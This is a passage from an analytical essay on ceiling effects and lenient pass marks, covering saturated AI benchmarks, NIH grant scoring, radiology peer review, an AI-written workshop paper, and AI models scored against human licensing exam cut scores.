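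A high score on a saturated test is also weak evidence of ability on harder work in the same field. Agarwal and Jain report that Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 98.6% on MATH-500, which would have put it third among the five leading systems that Akhtar and colleagues list for that benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 11.2% with tools, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. The gap shows that systems with near-perfect scores on one test can be far apart on another. It doesn't prove that Sarvam-105B is worse at the problems in MATH-500, because Humanity's Last Exam covers much more than mathematics.

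#### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" for a benchmark whose leading systems are indistinguishable but not near its ceiling. LiveBench's leaders scored about 79%, so its index of 0.99 doesn't mean they had solved it. They may have shared a weakness that later systems will overcome.

The index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the highest score so far as an estimate of the ceiling. Scores of 52% and 50% on 1,000 questions give an index of 0.97, which is higher than the 0.93 for scores of 92% and 90%. Readers therefore can't count the 29 benchmarks in the high categories as 29 solved tasks without checking the scores themselves.

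Some tasks have a ceiling below 100%, so even the scores may not show whether there is room for improvement. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that no system can reliably produce the expected answer when the question leaves out information that determines it. A request for a good poem, for instance, doesn't specify the reader's taste. When Majumdar applied the saturation index to different kinds of benchmarks, the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had top scores close to 100%, while most writing benchmarks were highly saturated at scores well below that.

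This pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if writing systems had stopped improving or if noisy grading had limited their scores. Testing whether people who know the intended reader can score higher would help distinguish a permanent ceiling from a temporary one.

### Remedies

The right remedy depends on the cause. Harder items won't correct a lenient rater, and subtracting a rater's leniency won't separate candidates who all received the top mark. If the scale is too coarse, clearer descriptions or more steps may help, which is why conferences have changed their reviewers' scales. If the candidates are similar, a longer test can detect smaller differences, but reporting a tie may be more sensible.

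#### Harder items

New items directly address a ceiling effect if their difficulty suits the candidates. In Esposito and Zhang's model (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026), an item is most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading systems. An item does not help rank systems if they all pass it or all fail it.

Esposito and Zhang also assume in their model that replacement items become more expensive at an increasing rate, because few experts can write them. This seems plausible. A harder test may also measure something different. If examiners replace short calculations with long word problems, some of the new spread in scores will come from differences in reading ability.

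#### Paired comparisons

Examiners can sometimes tell systems apart without adding questions. In the example with scores of 92% and 90% on 1,000 questions, both systems answered the same questions, so only those that one system got right and the other got wrong show which is better. The standard error doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the systems had answered different questions.

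Suppose the stronger system correctly answers 30 questions that the weaker one misses, and the weaker system correctly answers 10 that the stronger one misses. If the systems were equally good, the difference in counts would have a standard error of about √40, or 6.3. The actual difference is 20, or 3.2 standard errors, compared with 1.6 if the systems' errors had been independent. Benchmark operators can make this calculation possible by publishing results for each question.

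Another approach is to compare how systems reach their correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly and had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder questions, with a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline. Scoring each solution separately gave an error of 1.01, which was not a statistically reliable improvement over the baseline.

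The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the older ones, ignoring any progress. The method also failed when the type of system changed. In mathematics, predictions based on models from late 2024 were too low for the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The error rose to 6.20, compared with 0.24 for non-reasoning models released in the same period. This is a serious weakness because a developer would most want a warning about a new kind of system.

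#### Item response models

The Rasch model is the simplest item response model. Other models can give more credit for questions that separate strong systems from weak ones. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), systems with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 differed by nearly five standard units of estimated ability.

Much of that gap probably comes from the scale, which, like odds, stretches differences near 100%. The estimates put the systems in almost the same order as the raw scores, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 1. The stretching therefore makes large differences in failure rates easier to see but adds little information about which system is safer.

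The models also depend on assumptions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists two: that one underlying ability drives the answers to a task, and that answers to different items are independent once that ability is known. Benchmarks with groups of similar questions may violate the second.

Choi's simulations suggest that the extra work is worthwhile when candidates answer only easy items. With 12 easy items from a bank of 25, two item response models predicted performance on the whole bank with an error of about 0.10, compared with 0.24 for the raw percentage. When a very strong group answered every item, the raw percentage was more accurate, with an error of 0.054 against 0.068 and 0.094 for the two models. The models had pulled the strong candidates' estimates towards the average of an earlier, weaker group.

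#### Retirement

A benchmark that can no longer distinguish between the systems of interest may need to be retired. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes criteria for retiring all or part of a benchmark, and warns that outdated benchmarks can exaggerate what systems can do. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the retirement criteria when the benchmark is designed, which would prevent its operators from keeping it in use because the scores look impressive.

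Retiring a benchmark can also make models harder to compare. Agarwal and Jain found no published scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, for the four leading models they surveyed, so they couldn't compare those models with Sarvam-105B, which scored 90.6%. They could compare scores on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, where Sarvam-105B scored 81.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 91.6%. Developers can avoid some of this loss if they stop using an old benchmark to rank the best systems but still use it to test smaller ones or to check that an update hasn't damaged a basic skill. A saturated test of a dangerous capability is different because it can no longer rule that capability out.

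## High pass rates in graded peer review

In graded peer review, experts score the work of others in their field. The scores often cluster at the favourable end of the scale, so a good score may mean little until a reader knows how much of the other work scored as well and whether a second set of reviewers would agree.

### Grant applications at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, sends each grant application to a panel of scientists called a study section. The Center for Scientific Review's *A Pilot Study of Half-Point Increments in Scoring* describes the usual procedure. Three reviewers write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 to 9, where 1 is the best. The panel discusses roughly the better half of its applications, then votes. NIH averages the votes and multiplies by ten to get a final score between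 10 and 90.

For most standard research grants, NIH also converts the score into a percentile by comparing it with the scores the same study section gave in that round and the previous two. This corrects for a panel that is lenient towards everyone, but it can't separate applications that the panel scored equally.

NIH (2025) reports that around half of its institutes, centers and offices used to set a cut score, called a payline, based on scores or percentiles. A percentile payline depends on rank, so lenient panels don't raise the share of applications that NIH funds, but they do make it harder to tell which ones should be funded.

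#### From 41 steps to 9

Until 2009, NIH reviewers scored applications from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, which gave them 41 possible scores. NIH's *Scoring System and Procedure* (2009) gives two main reasons for replacing this scale with nine whole numbers. Even experienced reviewers struggled to make 41 reliable distinctions, and their ratings had become steadily more favourable, which compressed the scores and made them less useful for funding decisions.

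The new scale had a description for each number. A 2 was for an "outstanding" application with negligible weaknesses, a 5 for a good one with at least one moderate weakness, and a 9 for one with very few strengths. NIH told reviewers to use the full range and to expect few 1s or 9s. It also warned them against converting old scores to new ones, because a 3 on the new scale was meant to indicate a considerably better application than a 2.0 on the old one.

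These changes addressed two problems. Clearer descriptions might reduce compression by making lenient reviewers stricter. Fewer steps can stop reviewers from reporting distinctions they can't reliably make, but can't spread scores out.

#### The return of compression

By 2016 the scores were bunching again. The Center for Scientific Review, which organises much of NIH's peer review, found that many applications scored between 20 and 40, often with many tied at exactly 20 and 30. According to an NIH summary reposted by Boise State University, reviewers gave most applications a 2, 3 or 4, and most panels rarely gave a 1. In the panels with the most compressed scores, competitive applications got only 1s and 2s.

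Some of this bunching was to be expected, because panels mainly discuss the better half of applications and have little reason to use the worst scores. The voting procedure probably adds to it. After the discussion, the assigned reviewers announce their scores, and any member who wants to vote outside that range has to say so. If all three reviewers announce a 2, most members will presumably vote 2 as well, and the final score will be close to 20.

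Low funding may also encourage compression. NIH tells reviewers to ignore paylines, but the Center for Scientific Review suspects that some worry about whether an application will be funded. A reviewer who thinks that a 3 will keep a good application from being funded may give it a 2. DrugMonkey, a blogger who has served on NIH panels, thinks that practically every reviewer shades scores towards "fund" or "don't fund" (*NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, 2026). If so, a score partly reflects a guess about the score needed for funding, and reviewers will use even less of the scale when the payline gets stricter.

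#### The half-point pilot

NIH then tested whether more steps in the scoring scale would help. In two review rounds in 2016, reviewers voted officially in whole numbers and also gave unofficial scores, which could differ from their votes by half a point in either direction. The Center for Scientific Review compared the two sets of results for 1,371 discussed applications from 39 study sections.

Depending on the study section, between 40% and 80% of applications got a different final score. When reviewers changed a score, they were more likely to make it worse than better. The peaks at 20, 30 and 40 shrank, but new ones formed near 25 and 35. The rank correlation between the official and half-point results was at least 0.90 in every study section. The table shows how compression changed at three points on the scale.

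| Official score | Study sections with less compression | With more compression | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 13% | 38% |
| 25 | 33% | 8% | 59% |
| 30 | 54% | 5% | 41% |

The Center for Scientific Review concluded that half points had a minimal effect and were of limited use. An earlier account of the same 1,371 applications, *Testing of 2 Application Ranking Approaches at the National Institutes of Health* by Nakamura, Rubinstein and colleagues, was more favourable. It reported that half points had spread the scores and halved the number of ties, and that 72% of reviewers surveyed recommended adopting them. The team planned a full test under real conditions.

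Both accounts can be right, since breaking ties doesn't require spreading scores far. A half-point vote can move an application by at most five points on the 10-to-90 scale, so a high rank correlation was likely from the start. Reviewers had also just committed to a whole number, and a scale that allowed half points from the beginning might have produced larger changes.

Even with a correlation of 0.90, the two scales could lead to different funding decisions. If both sets of scores followed bell curves and NIH funded the best fifth of the discussed applications, about a quarter of the funded applications would differ between the scales. The pilot had no independent measure of quality, so it couldn't show whether the half-point decisions were better. Reviewers may have used half points to express real distinctions that were lost in whole-number scores, or they may have been adding noise.

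#### Where panels agree

In another trial, covering 32 study sections and 836 applications, Nakamura and colleagues asked reviewers to rank the ten best applications at the end of the meeting. Reviewers generally agreed on the best two or three but disagreed more about applications with poorer scores, and their rankings were often inconsistent with the scores they had given.

The half-point pilot covered about 35 discussed applications per study section, which suggests that each section reviewed around 70. Two or three out of 70 is only about the top 4%. A payline at the 10th percentile would fund seven, so a typical panel would already have been choosing among applications that its members disagreed about.

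*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* similarly found that experienced reviewers were relatively consistent with one another, and with their own judgments two weeks later, when they scored a proposal without weaknesses. They were less consistent on proposals with weaknesses. One explanation is that reviewers can all recognise an excellent proposal but differ over how much a particular flaw matters.

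Several studies have measured how well individual reviewers agree. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 for medical research, although one more complex analysis found 0.80. If a single reviewer's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of n independent reviewers is

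nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.2, three reviewers have a reliability of 0.43 and twenty have 0.83. A study section may have twenty voting members, but most of them haven't written a critique and rely on the same three colleagues. Their votes are therefore not independent, and the panel's reliability is probably lower than 0.83 and closer to 0.43.

Close scores are especially hard to separate. Suppose independent reviewers' scores for the same application have a standard deviation of one point, and two applications truly differ by half a point. It would take about 31 reviewers per application for a difference of that size to be statistically significant. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* also concludes that choosing between closely scored applications requires more reviewers than NIH was considering.

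#### What discussion changes

*Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites research in which assigned reviewers' scores generally converged after discussion, but estimates that discussion moved only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) notes that many observers had the impression that discussion made little practical difference.

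Changing the funding outcome for 10% to 13% of proposals is a larger effect than it sounds when funding is scarce. If an agency funds 20% of proposals and equal numbers move above and below the funding line, discussion replaces between a quarter and a third of the funded list.

It is less clear whether discussion improves the list. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable overall. This is possible because one panel may converge on the view of its most persuasive reviewer while another converges on a different view. Agreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence that a second panel would reach the same decision.

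The Marie Curie study of applications for European Union research fellowships found high agreement between reviewers even before they met. It attributes this partly to the high quality of the proposals, which generally scored well. Reviewers who all give high scores to a strong field may agree closely on the level of each proposal and still be unable to rank them.

#### Do better scores predict better research?

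The most direct outside check is what the funded projects produced. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 funded grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. An earlier analysis of the data had found that grants with better percentiles tended to be more productive, as measured by citations, but Fang and colleagues concluded that the percentiles discriminated poorly between more and less productive grants.

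Their analysis covers only a narrow part of the scale. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that a study of funded grants can miss a link between scores and later impact because it excludes most of the applications reviewers screened. NIH funded 17.4% of the 39,337 applications in the paper's sample. As in the earlier example of selected applicants, the narrower range of scores weakens any correlation.

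The same study also found that funded projects differed from the applications reviewers had read, and that the differences were greater for applications with worse percentiles. Peer review might therefore have predicted the impact of the original plans better than the results suggest.

These objections weaken any claim that NIH's scores are uninformative, but they don't help an institute choose between applications at the 5th and 15th percentiles, where Fang and colleagues' result is most relevant. Reviewers may separate strong applications from weak ones quite well and still order the strong ones poorly.

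#### The 2026 proposal

In August 2026, NIH proposed to stop reporting final scores and percentiles. Under its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), panels would vote as before, but applicants, program staff, institute leaders and advisory councils would see only one of three categories. "Most Competitive" would cover the top 25% of applications, "Competitive" the next 25%, and "Not Discussed" the rest. NIH would still release the written critiques, the scores on individual criteria and summaries of the discussions.

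The proposal follows from a funding strategy that NIH announced in November 2025, under which institutes no longer rely on paylines. NIH argues that scores are estimates that discriminate imperfectly between applications, and that staff should weigh them against scientific priorities, existing grants and budgets. NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) adds that the agency made the categories large enough to avoid creating artificial paylines.

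The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects that peer review would become more of an eligibility screen. It accepts that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications, but points out that they can still show an important difference between an application near the top of a group and one near the bottom. It also expects that outsiders would find it harder to see when NIH departs from reviewers' judgments. FASEB, a federation of American biological societies, recommends publishing the categories alongside the scores and percentiles.

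The evidence above supports NIH's premise more than its remedy. Small differences between scores are often noise, so a strict payline gives them too much weight. But the top category would give an application at the 2nd percentile the same label as one at the 24th, even though the ranking trial suggests that panels can agree on their best two or three. NIH could instead publish a margin of error with each score, which would discourage staff from relying on small differences and leave the large ones visible.

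Money is also too scarce for a place in the top category to guarantee funding. DrugMonkey puts the overall success rate at about 13% in the 2025 financial year, down from about 20% in recent years. If that rate continued, nearly half of the "Most Competitive" applications would go unfunded even if no other application received a grant. Staff would have to choose among them using the critiques and their own priorities.

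Reviewers might adapt too. DrugMonkey asks, but doesn't answer, whether reviewers whose scores no longer matter should write their critiques in the language of current policy to win over staff. If they did, they could express leniency in their critiques instead of their scores, which would make it harder to measure.

Comments on the proposal closed on 13 October 2026. NIH said it would publish an analysis of the comments and use them to inform a final recommendation, but it does not appear to have announced a decision by early November. DrugMonkey still called the change a proposal on 2 November.

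NIH has already moved partly in the same direction. Because of a record number of applications, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* limits discussion in most meetings for the January 2027 round to 30–35% of applications. Panels label the middle third "competitive but not discussed" and the lowest third "not competitive and not discussed". If NIH adopted the proposed categories without returning to longer meetings, "Competitive" would contain only the 5–10% of applications that a panel discussed but did not place in its top quarter.

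DrugMonkey reports that staff may consider the middle third for funding, and suspects that they already give scores less weight. The blogger inferred from the public list of awards that some applications from a recent panel had been funded despite unimpressive scores, while better-scoring ones had not. DrugMonkey didn't know the final scores, so this is only an impression.

### Radiologists' reports under RADPEER

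At NIH, a favourable score often isn't enough to win a grant. Peer review in radiology is more like a lenient examination, because nearly every report passes.

RADPEER is a peer-review programme run by the American College of Radiology. Radiologists reading a new scan often compare it with an older one of the same patient, and RADPEER asks them to grade a colleague's report on the older scan. Under the scale introduced in 2016, a 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report. A 2 means the report missed or misread something that a radiologist would not ordinarily be expected to get right, and a 3 means it missed or misread something that most radiologists should have got right. Reviewers can add a letter to show whether a discrepancy was likely to matter clinically.

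RADPEER has no single pass mark, so the pass rate depends on which grades a department counts. If 960 of 1,000 reports get a 1, 30 get a 2 and 10 get a 3, the pass rate is 96% if only reports that colleagues agree with count as passes, and 99% if reports with excusable errors count too. A department could report either figure as its quality score.

One pilot of RADPEER recorded 99.1% agreement, while some studies in which a second radiologist read trauma scans found initial discordance of 26% to 37%. This difference doesn't show that RADPEER reviewers missed a quarter or more of all errors.

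#### Why the two figures are not comparable

The mix of cases is different. A scan of a patient with multiple injuries can show dozens of structures, and radiologists often read it quickly. They usually have less to disagree about on routine follow-up scans. Suppose two radiologists agree on any single finding 98% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across findings. They would agree on 98% of reports that cover one finding, but disagree somewhere in 26% of reports that cover 15 findings and 37% of reports that cover 23. Radiologists with the same level of skill can therefore have a high agreement rate on one set of cases and a high discordance rate on another.

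Blinding also affects which errors reviewers find. A RADPEER reviewer must see the original report to grade it, and someone who reads that a lung is clear may look at it less carefully. A blinded second radiologist, who reads the scan without seeing the first report, isn't influenced in this way. But RADPEER reviewers also see a newer scan, and a tumour that is obvious there can draw attention to a faint shadow on the old one. This makes them more likely than a blinded reader to find some errors.

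The two approaches count different things as disagreement. Double-reading studies may count any difference in findings, including a small fracture that needs no treatment. "Initial" discordance is also recorded before the radiologists settle who was right, so it includes cases in which the second reader made the mistake. If one in ten discordant reports contained an error that affected the patient, a discordance rate of 26% to 37% would mean that about 3% to 4% of all reports contained such an error.

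Even after these adjustments, 99.1% agreement leaves the true error rate uncertain. Suppose reviewers flag 0.9% of all reports and never criticise a sound one. They catch 90% of flawed reports if 1% of all reports contain an error that deserves a lower grade, but only 18% if 5% do.

A department could distinguish between these possibilities by having independent radiologists reread a random sample of scans without seeing the original reports, and having a panel settle the disagreements and judge their importance. It would also have to apply the same rules to the same mix of scans, so it can't rely on comparing RADPEER's figure with a discordance rate from another hospital's trauma unit.

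Reviewers have reasons to be somewhat lenient. They usually grade colleagues, who may later grade them, and hospitals can use the grades to decide whether a doctor may continue to practise there. Giving a 1 is also quicker than giving a poor grade, which may require extra paperwork and an awkward conversation.

#### From grades to peer learning

Many radiology departments have replaced graded review with peer learning. Radiologists submit cases that taught them something, including mistakes, near misses and unusually good diagnoses. The department removes names where it can and discusses the cases as a group without assigning grades.

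The high pass rate was part of the reason for the change to peer learning. If reviewers flag 0.9% of reports, a department must review more than 1,000 to find ten discrepancies to learn from. A radiologist who knows that an error could count against a colleague also has a reason not to report it. Peer learning reduces both problems because people can choose instructive cases and discuss them without deciding who failed.

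The grades were also weak evidence about individuals. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 reports from each of two radiologists, one whose reports are flagged at the average rate of 0.9% and one whose rate is twice that. The average radiologist would have two or fewer reports flagged about 73% of the time, and the worse one about 30% of the time. A department that investigated everyone with three or more flagged reports would therefore miss many radiologists with high rates and investigate many with average rates.

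Peer learning can't replace every use of a pass rate. Radiologists choose which cases to submit, so the number of errors discussed doesn't show how common errors are. A department with more submissions may just have staff who are more willing to talk about mistakes. To find out whether a particular radiologist is safe, a department still needs blinded rereading of a random sample, with a cut score chosen in advance.

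### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The Japanese company Sakana AI and academic researchers developed The AI Scientist, a system that proposes research ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code for experiments, and drafts papers about the results. In a test they described in *Nature* in March 2026, the developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average reviewer score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance. The developers withdrew it before publication, as planned.

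The result is notable because reviewers judged a complete paper, including its experiments and argument, in a process designed for human researchers. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. The developers judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. That judgment carries some weight because they had an interest in presenting the system favourably, but it does not replace a blinded review.

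#### One pass out of three

The paper that passed was also one of three submitted, and the other two failed. If each paper had been as good as a typical submission, with a 70% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one passing would have been 97%. Even with a 30% chance each, it would have been 66%. At least one AI-written paper was therefore likely to pass peer review over a wide range of quality.

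The exact result, one pass out of three, is more informative. Its probability is 19% if each paper had a 70% chance of passing and 44% if each had a 30% chance, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favour of the lower figure. This is weak evidence that the submissions were worse than the workshop's average, and it assumes that the three decisions were independent.

People had also chosen the three papers from a larger output. If they chose well, the system's average paper was worse than the three submitted. A laboratory with an expert who can pick out the best drafts might still find such a system useful, but one that planned to submit everything should expect a lower pass rate, and the workshop result can't show how much lower.

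#### How consistent are reviewers?

A single acceptance is also partly luck. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. For 23% of these papers, one committee accepted the paper and the other rejected it. The organisers estimated that if they had repeated the whole process, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

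Those two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of papers. Two committees choosing the same share at random would have disagreed on about 35% of papers, so the reviewers did better than chance. But a paper accepted by one committee had only an even chance of being accepted by the other. The organisers' analysis suggested that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

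A simple model can estimate how this inconsistency would affect the workshop. If paper quality and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves, a correlation of about 0.56 between two committees' overall scores would reproduce the NeurIPS results. The table applies the same amount of noise to acceptance rates of 70% and 32%.

| Quality of the paper among all submissions | Accepted when 70% pass | Accepted when 32% pass | At least one of three such papers accepted when 70% pass |
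|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 26% | 2% | 59% |
| 20th percentile | 44% | 5% | 82% |
| 50th percentile | 79% | 24% | 99% |
| 80th percentile | 96% | 60% | over 99% |
| 90th percentile | 99% | 77% | over 99% |

A paper worse than 80% of submissions would still have a 44% chance of being accepted at the workshop's acceptance rate, compared with 5% at the main conference's. Someone who submitted three papers of that quality to the workshop would probably get at least one accepted.

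In the model, both venues receive the same papers and have equally consistent reviewers. But workshops often attract early or unfinished work, so a paper at the 20th percentile at the workshop may be weaker than one at the 20th percentile at the conference. Workshop reviewing may also be less consistent, which would make a pass even less informative.

Decisions at the workshop would look more stable than those at NeurIPS. In the model, a second committee would accept about 81% of the papers the first accepted at the workshop's 70% rate, compared with about 50% at the NeurIPS rate. Most of that difference comes from chance agreement, since a committee choosing at random would accept 70% of papers at the workshop and 23% at NeurIPS.

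The pass is evidence that, with people choosing the drafts, the system could produce a paper that reviewers found acceptable for a workshop. It is also strong evidence against the claim that every paper the system wrote was obviously unfit for review. It gives little reason to believe the system could regularly pass at the main conference.

In a stronger test, the organisers would submit a random sample of the system's papers, mixed with human papers, to two independent committees that didn't know which were which. With 100 papers from each source, they could compare acceptance rates instead of relying on one success. They could also apply the workshop's and the conference's cut scores to the same reviews to see how many of the system's papers passed only the lower one.

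## Human examination pass marks applied to AI systems

A licensing examination gives AI developers a ready-made cut score. If a system reaches the score that new doctors or lawyers need, it is tempting to conclude that it is competent to practise. That conclusion depends on five premises:

- The system answered the same kind of questions as human candidates, under the same conditions and scoring.
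- It answered from knowledge it can use elsewhere, and hadn't just memorised the questions.
- People who reach the cut score usually also have the skills that the examination doesn't test.
- AI systems that reach it have those skills too.
- The system will work under the conditions that the licence assumes.

### Tested knowledge and untested skill

Current language models probably have the knowledge that medical examinations test. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 15 configurations of generative models on 1,273 questions from MedQA, a public set of medical examination questions. Scores ranged from 78.3% to 96.9%. The Wilson interval for the top score runs from 95.8% to 97.7%, so chance matters much less here than it did on AusClinBench.

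Memorisation is a bigger concern because anyone can download the MedQA questions and answers. It can't be the whole explanation, since older models also identified conditions well in cases that doctors wrote for a trial described below.

Models may know less about subjects with less published text. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) reports that an open model with 31 billion parameters scored only 51.9% on material for nuclear reactor operators before researchers adapted it. The paper notes that medical and legal texts are abundant in training data, while reactor documents are not.

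The argument is weakest for skills the examination doesn't test. Someone who passes a medical licensing examination has usually worked with patients under supervision and will train further before practising alone. A panel setting the cut score can take this for granted. The Korean judges described earlier pictured a technologist one day into the job, so they were deciding how much knowledge is enough for a person who had completed the training, not for a system that hadn't.

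People who know the material on an exam also tend to have related skills that the exam doesn't test. Students learn both on the same courses, and the diligence that helps someone memorise drug doses probably also helps them check a prescription. A language model can learn the doses from text without treating anyone, so this correlation may not hold for language models.

Freyer and colleagues also tested 13 decision models, which choose between options that the user supplies and give a probability for each. These models can't interview a patient or explain a treatment, but the best of them scored 89.1%. A system can therefore do very well on the questions without being able to hold a conversation.

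All 15 generative configurations would pass at a cut score of 70%, so a pass wouldn't help a hospital choose between them. Unless all 15 are fit to practise, some incompetent systems would pass.

### A hard examination for construction managers

A pass mark can be low for AI models even when most human candidates fail to reach it. In *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on 689 multiple-choice questions from the official study guides for four American certifications. The models averaged 82% and 83%. Two of the certifications commonly use a cut score of 70%. One of these is the Certified Associate Constructor examination, which 233 of 691 candidates (34%) passed in spring 2024.

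GPT-4o scored 87% on the 100 study-guide questions for that examination, and Claude 3.7 scored 86%. The models may well know more of the material than most candidates do, although the candidates sat the real examination, which may be harder than the study-guide questions. The Wilson interval for 87 out of 100 runs from 79% to 92%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-4o's score and the cut score.

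The 34% pass rate shows that the cut score was high relative to what those candidates knew, but it could still be lenient for a model with different weaknesses. Each model answered only four of the nine questions with figures correctly, which is weak evidence because the interval for four out of nine runs from 19% to 73%. But a model that missed all nine would score only 1.3 percentage points lower overall, so a model that couldn't read drawings at all would still pass, even though construction managers have to read them.

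The score also doesn't show how a model went wrong. In one question, GPT-4o calculated a bond premium of $18,872.50, which wasn't among the options. It chose $19,974 as the closest and suggested that rounding might explain the difference. The examination counts this as one wrong answer, but a manager who explained away a discrepancy of about $1,100 on a building project might also explain away a larger one.

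When a question needed several steps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.5%, and Claude 3.7's from 86.7% to 77.6%. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found a similar decline for GPT-5-mini, from about 82% at the second level of difficulty to 71% at the fourth. If real work involves more steps than examination questions do, the overall score will tend to overstate how well a model would do that work.

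Newer models would probably score higher, but it isn't clear how much that would prove. Citing the Construction Management Association of America, Xiong and colleagues say there is no evidence that candidates who score well above the cut score do better at work than those who score close to it. They also note that people who pass draw on field experience that the models lack, and recommend the models only as supplementary tools.

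### Privacy examinations with an undisclosed conversion

Outsiders sometimes can't tell exactly which results are passes. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, gave ten models official sample papers for four certifications in privacy and AI governance. The certifying body requires 300 points to pass, on a scale that goes up to 500, but doesn't disclose how it weights the questions. Witherspoon and colleagues estimate that 300 points corresponds to answering between 66% and 83% of questions correctly.

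Ten models each took four exam papers, giving 40 results. By the counts in the study's appendix, 32 were at or above 83%, two were below 66%, and six were in between. Assuming a cut score of 66% therefore gives 38 passes, while assuming 83% gives 32. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 90% on every paper and passes under either assumption, but Llama 3 70B's score of 81.1% on US privacy law is a pass only under the lower one.

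A model can also have a high total score despite being weak in one subject. The study publishes scores by subject, but on the privacy technologist exam, each model's subject scores add up to 9 to 17 fewer correct answers than its stated total. Until someone explains the discrepancy, those scores aren't a reliable guide to the models' weaknesses.

Witherspoon and colleagues conclude that the best models match or exceed human-level performance. But they had only the estimated cut score, not scores from human candidates, and many people who pass will score well above the cut score.

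### GPT-4's percentile on the bar examination

How a system compares with real candidates depends on which candidates are used. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use to license lawyers. It scored about 298, and the most common pass mark was 270.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the 90th percentile figure came from the February 2019 examination in Illinois. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that most people who take the examination in February have already failed it in July. He calculated where the same score would fall in other groups.

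| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | about 15th |

The last drop in percentile comes from excluding people who failed. If about 30% of first-time candidates score below 270, someone at the 62nd percentile did better than about 46% of those who passed ((62 − 30) / 70).

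GPT-4 scored 28 points above the cut score whichever group Martínez compared it with, so his recalculation did not affect whether it passed. VnExpress reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion. He seems to be right that February candidates are a poor comparison for a claim about lawyers. His estimates for first-time candidates are less certain because he had to assume their scores followed a bell curve.

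Martínez also questioned the essay score, because the people who marked GPT-4's essays had neither the official marking guide nor official training. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but found that it depended on the prompt. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of questions correctly with a minimal prompt and 79.5% with a detailed one that included examples. Human candidates all receive the same instructions, while a developer can try several prompts and report the best result.

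In July 2026, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* still cited the original result, near the 90th percentile, even though it had been disputed.

### An examination with practical tasks

Examinations that include practical work test more of the job. *Mind the Gap* (2026), from Microsoft Research, used 200 practical tasks from China's National Computer Rank Examination, in which candidates edit documents, spreadsheets and slides. When the models had to write all their code in one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 36.6% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 36.2%. GPT-5.5 earned 68.8% when it worked as an agent that could run its code, correct errors and use more of the Office software. Newer models may do better, but the comparison shows how much a score can depend on a system's tools.

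The full examination includes knowledge questions as well as practical Office tasks, and the pass mark is 60 out of 100. At Level 1, the practical tasks carry 60 points, and Opus 4.7 earned about 41% of the points on tasks at that level. That would give it roughly 25 points, so full marks on everything else would bring it to 65 and a pass. At Level 2, the practical tasks carry 80 points and it earned about 33%, so even full marks on everything else would leave it at about 46. The practical skill needed to pass therefore depends on how the parts are weighted, even when the pass mark is the same.

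### Members of the public using language models

An examination question usually includes the important facts, whereas a practising doctor has to find out what is wrong from a patient who may not know which symptoms matter. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much this difference matters.

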